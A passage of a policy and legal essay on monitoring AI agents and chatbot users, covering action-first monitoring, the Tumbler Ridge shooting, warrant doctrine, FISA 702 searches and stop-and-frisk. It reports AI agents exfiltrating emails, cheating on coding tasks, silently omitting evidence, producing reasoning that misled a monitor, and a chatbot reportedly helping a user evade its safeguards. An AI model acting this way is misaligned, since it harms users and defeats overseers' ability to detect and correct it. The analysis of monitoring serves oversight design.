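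The source of a suspicion matters more than its accuracy. When both checks in the earlier example flagged a session, they were right only 15% of the time, but the flag could still justify reading the flagged passage because something in that record had prompted it. The 44% figure is higher, but it is based entirely on what somebody else did.

If the six agents were working for six different lawyers, the provider would have reason to check what each agent produced after seeing the cheat, but no reason to read what the lawyers asked for.

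### Looking at actions first

A provider can keep that distinction by monitoring what the agent does and not reading the user's content until one of the agent's actions gives reason to. Before the law firm's agent starts work, the firm could list what the job requires. For example, it might allow the agent to read one mailbox and write to one folder, but not to contact any outside server. The monitoring software gets this list and a stream of events showing which programs the agent runs, which folders it opens, where it tries to connect and how much data it tries to send.

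When the agent tries to send 38 emails to an unfamiliar server, the software blocks the transfer because the list of permissions doesn't allow it. A reviewer may read the lawyer's instructions and whatever the agent had read just before the attempt only after this block. The third trigger in the earlier example required software to read every user's instructions to work out the task. A list of permissions makes most of that reading unnecessary.

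Anthropic now asks something similar of outside organisations that test its unreleased models. Their prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed, and a monitor given those limits should alert a person and end the run if the model exceeds them. But Anthropic wants the monitor to read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, which is easier to accept in a test with invented data than in a law firm.

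The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about how much one can tell from an agent's actions alone. Anthropic ran the classifiers that normally block hacking on the actions from three of the incidents, without the instructions. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, and a single flag would have been enough to end the session. But these classifiers flag legitimate security work so often that Anthropic doesn't use them in its hacking tests.

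Two less specialised monitors had mixed results. One was Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, and the other was an offline monitor that reviews records afterwards.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-mode classifier | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Flags the incident, because the model wrote about the harm |
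| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flags about 50% of actions | Not reported | Would probably miss the incident |

With Mythos 5, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted, and the monitor did far better when it couldn't see that reasoning. With the internal research model, by contrast, the actions looked so much like an ordinary exercise that the monitor relied on the model's own remark that it had caused harm. OpenAI's confidence that agents reveal their plans in their reasoning is therefore only partly justified. A provider would do better to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and to take an alert from either seriously.

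For an ordinary customer, the monitor that reads the reasoning is also the more intrusive one, because an agent's reasoning about the law firm's emails will often quote or summarise them. Under an action-first arrangement, the provider would leave that monitor off until something triggered it, and so would probably miss a failure like the internal research model's.

Action-first monitoring also cannot detect harm that consists entirely of words, such as a fraudulent letter or advice on making a weapon, because the agent may do nothing unusual in writing them. It misses harm that stays within the agent's permissions, too. Vaid's cheating agents were allowed to submit code, and only someone who read the code could tell that they had cheated. If the law firm's agent left out the emails that hurt the client's case without saying so, its list of actions could still show nothing wrong.

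An agent's actions can also contain private content. A web search can include a client's name, and a folder name can reveal what a lawsuit is about. The monitoring software can hide some of this, for instance by reporting that the agent opened "client folder 12", but it needs the real destination of a connection to check whether the connection is safe.

The permissions can also be wrong. If the firm's list is too narrow, the agent will keep stopping, and whoever set it up will be tempted to allow everything. If the list allows any outside server, transferring the 38 emails will not trigger anything. A small firm will probably accept the default, so the provider's choice of default matters a lot.

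How much of the record a monitor needs to see depends largely on what the agent can do. An agent that can delete files, spend money or contact any server may warrant a monitor that reads everything, as OpenAI's does, because a mistake could be serious and hard to undo. If the law firm's agent works on a copy of the mailbox and has no internet connection, about the worst it can do is sort the emails badly. The monitor would then need to check only the agent's actions, and the lawyer could check the sorting.

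## When should a flag reach the police, and whose search is it then?

A provider should report a user to the police when a human reviewer has found specific facts in the flagged material that point to serious violence. The number of facts to require is hard to set, because a strict rule will miss some attackers and a loose one will send officers to many harmless people. A company that scans for its own reasons isn't conducting a government search, but it can become the government's agent if officials require the scan or push hard enough for it.

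### What happened before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) describes the software as a scan for misuse, including possible furthering of violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened next in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. People reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

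Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, reports that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police.

On 10 February 2026 the same user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it discovered that she had used a second account only after her name became public.

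| Stage | What OpenAI did | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning | Software flagged the account eight months before the attack | Worked |
| Human reading | Staff reviewed the account and disagreed about the danger | Found the breach of the rules |
| Action against the account | OpenAI banned the account | Worked until the user opened another |
| Referral | OpenAI applied its threshold and did not tell the police | Failed by OpenAI's later criteria |
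| Detecting a returning user | OpenAI's system missed the second account | Failed |

The case is weak evidence for scanning more people, because the scanner had already found the right account among hundreds of millions of users and the failures came afterwards.

Some of the staff objected at the time to the decision not to refer the account, and OpenAI now says it would refer the same account if it found it today. Both are reasons to think the decision was wrong. The attack in February doesn't prove that the reviewers misread what they saw in June, just as courts don't let the police justify a search by what it turned up. Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months, but perhaps little more to act on than violent scenarios typed into a chatbot.

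### The new criteria

Under the old criteria, reviewers apparently looked for a target, a means and a time. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its criteria "more flexible", because a user who does not discuss all three with ChatGPT may still pose a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds its scanners use.

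The change makes sense, since someone planning a shooting has little reason to tell a chatbot the date. But a second reviewer can check whether a user gave a target, a means and a time, whereas a "potential risk" is a judgment. OpenAI's letter does not list the facts that can replace those three. Obvious candidates are access to a weapon, a statement of intent outside any story, and a return to the same subject after a ban.

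O'Leary says the work with outside experts began several months before the letter, so it started before the attack. The letter doesn't mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI had banned under the stricter criteria. If the company had loosened its criteria in time, it could have rechecked the few cases its staff had disagreed about without scanning anyone new, and a reviewer might have seen the June account again.

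An agent's record may include a target, a means and a time and still not justify a referral to the police. Suppose the law firm defends a man accused of threatening his former partner, and its agent sorts his messages. The record then contains all three details, but the user is a lawyer doing an ordinary job, and a referral would give the police a defendant's confidential file. A reviewer therefore has to establish who wrote the messages before assessing how dangerous they sound.

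### The lawsuits and *Tarasoff*

On 21 September 2026 British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California. It was the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Families had filed seven in April, and teachers, students, a principal and others filed thirty more on 2 September. The province wants the company to pay for policing, health care and a new school.

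The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders declined. Plaintiffs who sued in early September allege a "conscious decision" not to warn, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). No court has tested these allegations. MobileSyrup (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety.

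The claim about failing to warn relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name Tatiana Tarasoff, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Justice Tobriner's opinion said that the protection of patient confidentiality ends when the public is in danger.

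*Tarasoff* resembles Tumbler Ridge in that someone disclosed violent thoughts in private, trained staff judged how serious they were, and the people in danger were not warned. But the psychologist in *Tarasoff* did call the police, and it didn't help. The duty exists because a therapist has a special relationship with a patient they have met and assessed, whereas an OpenAI reviewer sees some text from a stranger.

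The lack of a named victim may be a bigger obstacle. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), decided by the same court, a boy in custody had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if released. Officials released him to his mother, and within a day he killed a neighbour's son. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the boy had not threatened any identifiable child. If the Tumbler Ridge conversations named no one, OpenAI can rely heavily on *Thompson*. The province could answer that calling the police is practical even when warning a whole neighbourhood is not.

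OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). It also denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). It has made a similar argument in Florida, where a woman sued over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Moving the cases to Canada would not make the question of duty easier, because no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes a duty like this, according to a post by the lawyer kylaleelawyer.

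IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures are a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT helped her, although the magazine Mother Jones has reported that the chatbot also advised her on getting round its safeguards. They are less useful against the claim that OpenAI should have noticed her, because hundreds of refusals on one subject are about as clear a trigger as a provider could get from an account. Some of those refusals may have come after the ban.

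### What courts and legislators had done by December

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all the attacker's conversations sealed, but allowed narrow redactions, mainly of advice about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for sealing them, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police.

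Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Where the Act applies, a provider may volunteer the contents of messages to American authorities only in certain situations, such as an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, so a provider that referred people on vague worries could break the law. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, providers have more freedom to refer users, and users lose a protection that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society believes they have.

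British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating. The commissioner's office ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and in October the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). No ruling on that challenge had been reported by early December. OpenAI was citing the province's privacy law in California while fighting the province's privacy regulator in British Columbia. These positions are compatible, since a company can protect its users and still think an order goes too far. But outsiders can't judge OpenAI's decision in June without such documents.

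Bill C-34, which Canada's federal government introduced on 10 June, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). One advocate quoted in the article said the bill's effect would depend heavily on the details. A general duty to act responsibly doesn't by itself establish when a reviewer should call the police. British Columbia has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make someone accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

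### The case against a lower threshold

Giansante wants AI companies to have a legal duty to report, as banks do for suspected money laundering and health professionals do for dangerous patients. She sees no reason for AI companies to set their own standard and face no penalty for getting it wrong. She is right that without such a duty a company has reasons not to report, because a referral costs money and annoys customers.

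But the harm from a lower threshold falls mostly on people who were never going to hurt anyone. In an invented example, a provider has 500 million users, 500 of whom will commit serious violence in the coming year. With a strict threshold, the provider refers 20% of the 500 and one in 100,000 other users. With a looser one, it refers 40% of the 500 and one in 10,000 other users.

| Threshold | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
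|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | About 5,000 | 2% |
| Loose | 200 | About 50,000 | 0.4% |

Each additional dangerous user referred to the police comes with 450 mistaken referrals. That might be acceptable if the police responded to a mistaken referral with a polite phone call, but it is far too many if they send armed officers to the door of a suicidal teenager. Only about one referral in 250 would be a real case, instead of about one in 50, so the police might start to treat them all as routine.

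A bank risks a penalty if it fails to file a required report of suspicious activity, but almost nothing if it files an unnecessary one, so it has reason to report anything doubtful. American banks and other businesses under the same legal duty, such as casinos and money transmitters, filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. An AI company under a similar duty would have the same incentive.

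Mistaken reports harm people. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. The police obtained a warrant for his Google data and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore his account, according to Kashmir Hill's 2022 article in the New York Times.

People may also stop seeking help. Justice Clark warned in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who expect betrayal will avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that more violence will follow. Tobriner answered that the lives warnings may save justify the unnecessary ones. Some evidence supports Clark. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared American states over time and found that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. A single study of this kind can't settle the matter, and a chatbot is not a therapist,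 but someone afraid to confide in a therapist is probably also afraid to confide in a company that reports to the police.

Users can also switch to another chatbot. OpenAI says that after several cautious answers from ChatGPT in autumn 2025, the Tumbler Ridge attacker complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If every provider reports readily, the people most worth reporting may move to a model that runs on their own computer, where nobody can refuse them or suggest a helpline.

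None of this justifies the June decision, because a provider has options besides setting a high or low threshold. When a reviewer recommends a referral and a manager disagrees, the provider could let an outside expert decide. That would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, and it would add few mistaken referrals because it applies only to disputed cases. According to Giansante, Canadian officials and OpenAI discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. If the government chooses those experts, however, it begins to take part in the search.

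### When a company's scan becomes the government's

American courts decide whether a private search counts as the government's by looking at how far the government took part in it. *Skinner*, the railway drug-testing case, shows that the government can take part without ordering the search. Federal rules let the railways choose whether to run some of the tests, and the government argued unsuccessfully that those tests were private.

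The Supreme Court disagreed because of several features of the rules taken together. The rules overrode state laws and union contracts that hindered testing, and they gave the government a right to some of the samples and results. They also barred railways from bargaining away their power to test, and a worker who refused a test could not stay in the job. The Court saw these features as signs of the government's "encouragement, endorsement, and participation". The tests therefore had to be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, though the finding did not itself make them unlawful.

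OpenAI's dealings with Canada partly resemble this. Ministers asked for a direct line to the police, and OpenAI promised to work with the government on its criteria. (Canadian courts have their own test, which is whether the search would have taken place in the same way without the state's involvement.) But nobody has overridden OpenAI's contracts or stopped it from promising customers not to look at their data. A law that banned zero data retention would come much closer to *Skinner*, because providers could no longer give up their power to scan by contract.

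American law on child sexual abuse material avoids the problem by separating reporting from searching. A provider that learns of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and faces fines if it knowingly fails to. The same statute says that providers do not have to monitor users or search for such material. Appeals courts have relied on that distinction. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo and Facebook had not acted for the government when they investigated a user. The court reasoned that a duty to report is different from a duty to search and that the companies had their own business reasons to investigate, since few customers or advertisers want to share a service with child abusers.

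The government's own search can begin after a provider forwards a flagged message. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software flagged an email because one of its four attached images matched a known child abuse image. AOL forwarded the email unopened to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The center is a private non-profit, but the Tenth Circuit held that it counted as a governmental body or, failing that, as the government's agent. Federal law gives the center special duties and powers, including permission to possess images that would be illegal for anyone else to have.

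The analyst had also gone further than AOL, whose software had matched only one of the four images. The case went back to the trial court, which let prosecutors use the evidence against Ackerman because the searchers had acted in good faith. *United States v. Wilson* later required a warrant even for matched files if no employee had looked at them.

Under these cases, how much an AI provider's staff read before a referral affects what the police can read without a warrant. OpenAI's reviewers had read the Tumbler Ridge account, so the police could probably have read the same passages without a warrant. If a provider reads one flagged passage in the law firm's agent record and sends the police the whole record, an officer who opens the rest conducts a new search. The newer arrangements that keep text away from the provider's staff therefore make the police more likely to need a warrant, which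 is good for users and slows the police down.

A police request affects whose search it is more than anything the provider does alone. If a detective receives a referral and asks the provider to keep watching the account for another month, a court would very probably treat the continued monitoring as a government search because an officer asked for it, even though the provider's software, staff and terms have not changed.

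### Are the large companies state agents already?

Gray (2024), in *Is Google a State Agent?*, argues that many large technology companies already count as agents of the state under existing law, because they routinely share what they learn through surveillance with the government and the government has come to expect it. Gray separately argues that some of these companies have taken over roles that once belonged only to governments. Gray turns to the Fourth Amendment because Congress and most states have failed to pass broad privacy laws and people can't reasonably avoid the technology.

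Even then, Gray doesn't think companies would usually need warrants, since most of their surveillance has nothing to do with ordinary policing. Courts would instead require safeguards that suit each technology and balance the company's interests against privacy and public safety.

Justice Alito took the opposite view in a 2018 dissent that Gray quotes. He agreed that powerful companies may be among the greatest threats to privacy, but wrote that the Fourth Amendment "does not apply to private actors". Gray accepts that rule but disputes who counts as a private actor.

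Gray's claim that sharing results is enough to make a private party a state agent is harder to support. A shopkeeper who gives the police his camera footage every week does not become a state agent, even if the police come to rely on him. The decision in *Skinner* depended on legal pressure as well as shared results. If sharing alone made Google a state agent, defence lawyers could challenge its spam filter in any fraud case that began with a blocked email.

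A company's separation from the state can also protect its users. In *Chatrie*, the police dropped their request for fuller data on all 19 phones at Google's insistence. Under Gray's approach, a company could still refuse such a request, but it may be less inclined to if the law treats it as part of the government.

Gray's argument works better for particular activities than for whole companies. When a provider blocks an agent's transfer to protect a customer, the government isn't involved. When the provider designs a scanner with police advice, looks for what the police want and sends them the results through a dedicated channel, most of the features of *Skinner* are present, even if the statute calls the monitoring voluntary. The milder treatment Gray expects for companies would also be least available in that case, because the purpose would be ordinary law enforcement.

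### Why compelling the scan may spoil the evidence

In response to Tumbler Ridge, a legislature might order providers to scan for threats and report them. In the United States, that could make the evidence harder to use in court, because a scan required by the government would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. No judge could issue a warrant to scan everyone, since there would not be probable cause against all of a provider's customers. The government would have to rely on the special-needs exception, which the Supreme Court refused in *Ferguson* to apply to a hospital whose drug tests were meant to produce evidence for the police.

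If a court struck down the scan, it could exclude what the scan had found and perhaps the evidence the police collected because of it. The voluntary system avoids this risk only because the provider remains free not to look. Legislators who require scanning to get more evidence could therefore leave prosecutors with less usable evidence.

The danger is real but easy to overstate. Courts usually admit evidence if officers relied in good faith on a statute that no court had yet struck down, so the first defendants would probably fail to get the evidence excluded. A compelled scan that could recognise only known abuse images might not count as a search, under the reasoning of the drug-dog cases. A compelled scan for biological weapons might qualify as a special need if its main purpose were to stop the weapon. A compelled scan of ordinary conversations for signs of violence, with the results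 going straight to the police, would be the hardest to defend.

Requiring only reports also has a weakness, since a provider that never looks has nothing to report. The lawsuits against OpenAI could make this worse. British Columbia claims that the company undertook to detect and refer threats and did so carelessly. A company with no scanner would never face that claim, so if OpenAI loses on that point, other providers may decide it is safer to scan less or delete sooner. If courts instead follow *Tarasoff* in full and hold providers responsible for dangers they should have discovered, providers will have to scan to protect themselves. Judges would then have to decide whether the fear of a lawsuit is enough to make a company's scan a government search.

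A legislature can avoid much of this by requiring providers to prevent harm and leaving the search for evidence to the police. It could require providers to stop an agent that is about to empty someone's bank account, and to report only what their staff learn in doing so. The law firm's files would still pass through a scanner that the state had ordered, so a court might still review the scan. But the scan would protect the account even if no report reached a detective, and the hospital in *Ferguson* could not say the same of its tests.

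## Which is easier to abuse, watching everyone or choosing targets?

Watching everyone is easier to abuse on a large scale, because whoever holds the data can later search it for a different purpose. It is easier to abuse particular people when officials choose targets, because a vague trigger lets them pick whomever they like. The best evidence on both, from American intelligence and policing, suggests that the worst arrangement combines the two by storing data on a great many people and letting staff decide freely whose to open.

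### A database for watching foreigners

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets American intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' calls, emails and other messages from US companies without a court order for each person. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The office of the US intelligence director (ODNI, 2026) stresses that agencies must choose each target individually and may not collect in bulk. But when an American writes to a target, those messages also enter the database, even if nobody suspects the American of anything.

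The FBI receives part of this material, covering about 3.7% of the targets in 2024, and its staff can search it for an American's name or email address. A search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will, and be no broader than necessary. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how often staff broke these rules. They lacked the required facts when they searched for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

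Much of this came from carelessness and poor design. The FBI's systems searched the Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, so some staff didn't know they were searching it. With a batch function, staff could use one justification for thousands of names. From 2019 staff had to give a reason before reading the results of a search for an American, but they could choose it from a drop-down menu. In 2021 the court that supervises the programme doubted that a menu choice amounted to a written statement of facts. The government also told the court that over three months the FBI had made no searches for Americans purely to find evidence of crime, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

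| Twelve months to | FBI searches for Americans | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 852,894 | |
| November 2021 | 2,964,643 | One hacking investigation ran huge batches; the FBI then excluded the data by default and required a lawyer's approval for large batches |
| November 2022 | 119,383 | Staff had to write their own reasons |
| November 2023 | 57,094 | Staff faced penalties for repeated careless searches |
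| November 2024 | 5,518 | A new law required approval for every search for an American |
| November 2025 | 7,413 | |

The 2025 figure is about a third higher than the previous one, according to a letter to Congress reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). It is still 94% below the 2022 figure, and the rules that caused the drop were fairly simple.

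The remaining searches also seem better justified. Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 of them, including repeats, from the year after the new law and found that 127 broke the rules. Of the 68 that failed the basic standard, 37 were typing errors and only 18 lacked enough facts.

But the lawyers could review only the searches the system had recorded. In August 2024 they discovered a filter that let staff pick out the people a target had been talking to and read their messages. The system had not logged the filter's use or asked staff for a reason. The lawyers thought most of these searches would have met the standard, since each one narrowed an earlier search. Goitein (2026) told Congress that nobody knows how many of these searches there were or how many broke the rules. The FBI switched the filter off and later restored it with proper records.

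In March 2026 the court again objected to filtering tools, according to The American Prospect (2026), which credits the New York Times with revealing the ruling. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct from the public.

The tighter rules may also have made the FBI miss things. Several officials told the inspector general they worried that staff were no longer running searches they should run. They blamed paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of what some staff call "FISA jail", the penalties for improper searches. Nobody has studied whether they are right, and none of the interviewed staff who run searches said they were reluctant to do so. A provider that makes its reviewers justify every record they open should expect a similar complaint, and should measure what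 the reviewers miss before loosening the rule.

### A lawful store and a new search

In December 2024 a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American, unless an exception applies. The case, *United States v. Hasbajrami*, concerned a permanent US resident charged with supporting a terrorist organisation. The government released a declassified version of the ruling in January 2025, and Just Security's *Court Says Warrant Needed for U.S. Person Queries* calls it the first of its kind.

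Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that the government needs a warrant to search the messages even if it collected them lawfully, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains. She built on a 2019 appeals court decision that treated searching the database as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The privacy group EPIC quotes her reasoning that, without a warrant rule, the police could "amass a repository of communications".

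The ruling gave Hasbajrami little immediate help because the judge declined to exclude the evidence (Marquis, 2025). The appeals court heard the case on 28 April 2026 (ACLU, 2026) and does not appear to have ruled yet. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but collection continues under a court approval that should last until March 2027. Congress is still arguing over whether to restore the law and whether to add a warrant rule.

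The judge's reasoning applies well to AI providers. Suppose a provider keeps the law firm's traffic for 30 days to detect cyberattacks. That is a reason to store the traffic and scan it for attacks, but not to search it later for signs of tax evasion. Otherwise a provider could justify keeping everything by citing the most alarming danger it can name, and then search the traffic for whatever it liked.

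### People who read ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Their job was to rate the quality of the chatbot's replies, not to monitor safety or look for dangerous users.

According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the contractors do not get usernames, but they can see a summary above the prompt of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The summary sometimes shows earlier uses and roughly where the person lives. OpenAI first runs software to remove personal information, but acknowledges that it can miss some. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, though after publication it pointed to a help page. Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but only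 for users who have opted in, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

None of this shows that a contractor misused anything, and a company does need to check whether its model gives good answers. This is also a weaker example of changed purpose than the FBI's searches, since OpenAI may have meant to use conversations this way from the start. But users could easily misunderstand a promise that safety staff open a record only after a flag. The promise covers only those staff, so the company can still show the same conversation to another group for a different reason.

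Removing names would not help the law firm much either. If one of its lawyers pasted a client's emails into a personal account, a reader who knew the case could probably recognise it from the facts. Constantin notes a 2025 ruling by Europe's highest court that a company collecting people's data must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify them.

### Four million stops in New York

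Police in New York made 4.4 million street stops between January 2004 and June 2012. *Terry v. Ohio* required reasonable suspicion for each stop, so in principle this was triggered monitoring. In *Floyd v. City of New York*, Judge Scheindlin (2013) ruled that the city had violated the Fourth Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment.

About 6% of the stops led to an arrest and another 6% to a summons. The other 88%, nearly 3.9 million stops, led to no further action. Officers frisked someone in about half of all stops and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks.

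| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stops | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Share of the city's residents in 2010 | 23% | 29% | 33% |
| Stops in which police seized a weapon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops in which police seized other contraband | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Police stopped black New Yorkers about seven times as often as white New Yorkers, relative to their shares of the population. The city argued that the people stopped should be compared with people suspected of crimes. Scheindlin rejected this because the people stopped were overwhelmingly innocent, and nobody had shown that innocent people in an area resemble its criminal suspects. Analyses that took crime rates into account still found that police stopped black and Hispanic people more often.

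The lower rows of the table suggest why. If officers had required equally strong evidence before stopping anyone, they should have found weapons and drugs about as often in each group. They found both less often on black and Hispanic people, which suggests they stopped those people on weaker evidence. Average rates can mislead, since a few very obvious cases can raise one group's average. But Scheindlin also found that, other things being equal, stops of black people were less likely to lead to any further action.

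Officers recorded their reasons by ticking boxes on a form, marking "furtive movements" on about 42% of forms and "high crime area" on about 55%. One officer testified that a furtive movement could be changing direction, being fidgety or stuttering, according to the ABA Journal's *Stop-and-frisk tactics by New York cops violated Fourth and 14th Amendments*. Nearly everyone does one of these things on an ordinary day. The share of forms that named no specific crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009.

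Scheindlin found that at least 200,000 stops lacked reasonable suspicion, and thought the true number was far higher. The plaintiffs' expert had counted conservatively, leaving out, for example, stops where the form had only "furtive movements" and "high crime area" ticked. Senior officers had also pressed for more stops without a system for checking that each was lawful.

A trigger as bad as this can do worse than no trigger at all. New York's officers were supposed to have a reason for every stop, and 6% of their stops led to arrests. At the Indianapolis drug checkpoints, where police stopped cars in a fixed sequence without a reason to suspect any particular driver, 9% did. The comparison is rough, because drivers and pedestrians differ and the Indianapolis police had dogs.

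The plaintiffs wanted officers to follow the standard that already applied to stops, and a later agreement with the city recognised a court-appointed monitor, the ABA Journal reports. They didn't ask the police to give up stops, so *Floyd* counts more against stock reasons than against triggers. The FBI had the same problem with its drop-down menu, even though its staff worked with a database and New York's officers with people on the street. A provider would repeat the mistake if it let reviewers open a record by ticking "unusual activity".

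### What a dishonest provider could do

Suppose the law firm takes on a client who is suing the firm's AI provider, and an executive at the provider wants to know the firm's strategy. If the provider stores everyone's traffic, the executive can search it for every mention of the lawsuit. The search would find the firm's records, and perhaps those of a witness and a journalist whom the executive had never heard of.

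If the provider keeps only records that meet a trigger, the executive first has to know whom to target. The executive could then use a vague trigger such as "possible abuse" as an excuse to start watching the firm, but could not recover what the firm had typed before. The witness and the journalist would be safe unless the executive already knew about them.

Large searches also need fewer people than stops do. New York's 4.4 million stops took eight and a half years and a great many officers, any of whom could have refused an order or talked to a reporter. FBI staff ran nearly three million searches in a single year, mostly in large batches. A scanner removes the check those officers could provide, because it searches for whatever its operator enters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* argues that AI surveillance will concentrate power in even fewer hands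 and make corruption and selective enforcement easier.

Triggered monitoring is probably easier to abuse in small, everyday ways, because it takes only one employee with a grudge and a flexible reason. Such abuse can also be hard to prove. Scheindlin could compare stops by race because officers had to record each person's race and the result of the stop. A provider usually doesn't know its users' race or religion, so it could treat one group worse without anyone noticing, including its own managers. It could at least compare, by language or profession, how often reviewers find something in the records they open, and investigate if one group's rate is much lower.

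### Do people hold back when they feel watched?

People may avoid lawful subjects because they fear that someone will misuse the data, even if nobody does. Two well-known studies used the same event to look for this effect. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, that showed how widely the US government monitored the internet.

Jonathon Penney's 2016 study, *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by 20% to 30% after June 2013, depending on the measure, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Comparison articles on other subjects showed no similar drop.

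Reading about al-Qaeda is lawful, and most of these readers were surely harmless, so a fall of that size would be a serious harm. But interest in terrorism depends heavily on the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, two months before the revelations, probably raised the earlier figures. Views may also have fallen because students were on summer holiday, although that wouldn't explain a decline lasting more than a year. It is hard to tell from a single event and a few dozen articles how much of the fall was due to fear.

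Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used a broader design in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They took Google's figures for 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble. After June 2013, searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent compared with other terms, a much smaller fall than the one Penney found. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell as well.

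Comparing sensitive terms with neutral ones makes this the stronger design, because a general change in internet use should affect both. But Google's index measures a term's popularity relative to other searches, so a term's score can fall because people search more for something else. Some users may also have switched to a more private search engine and looked up the same things there.

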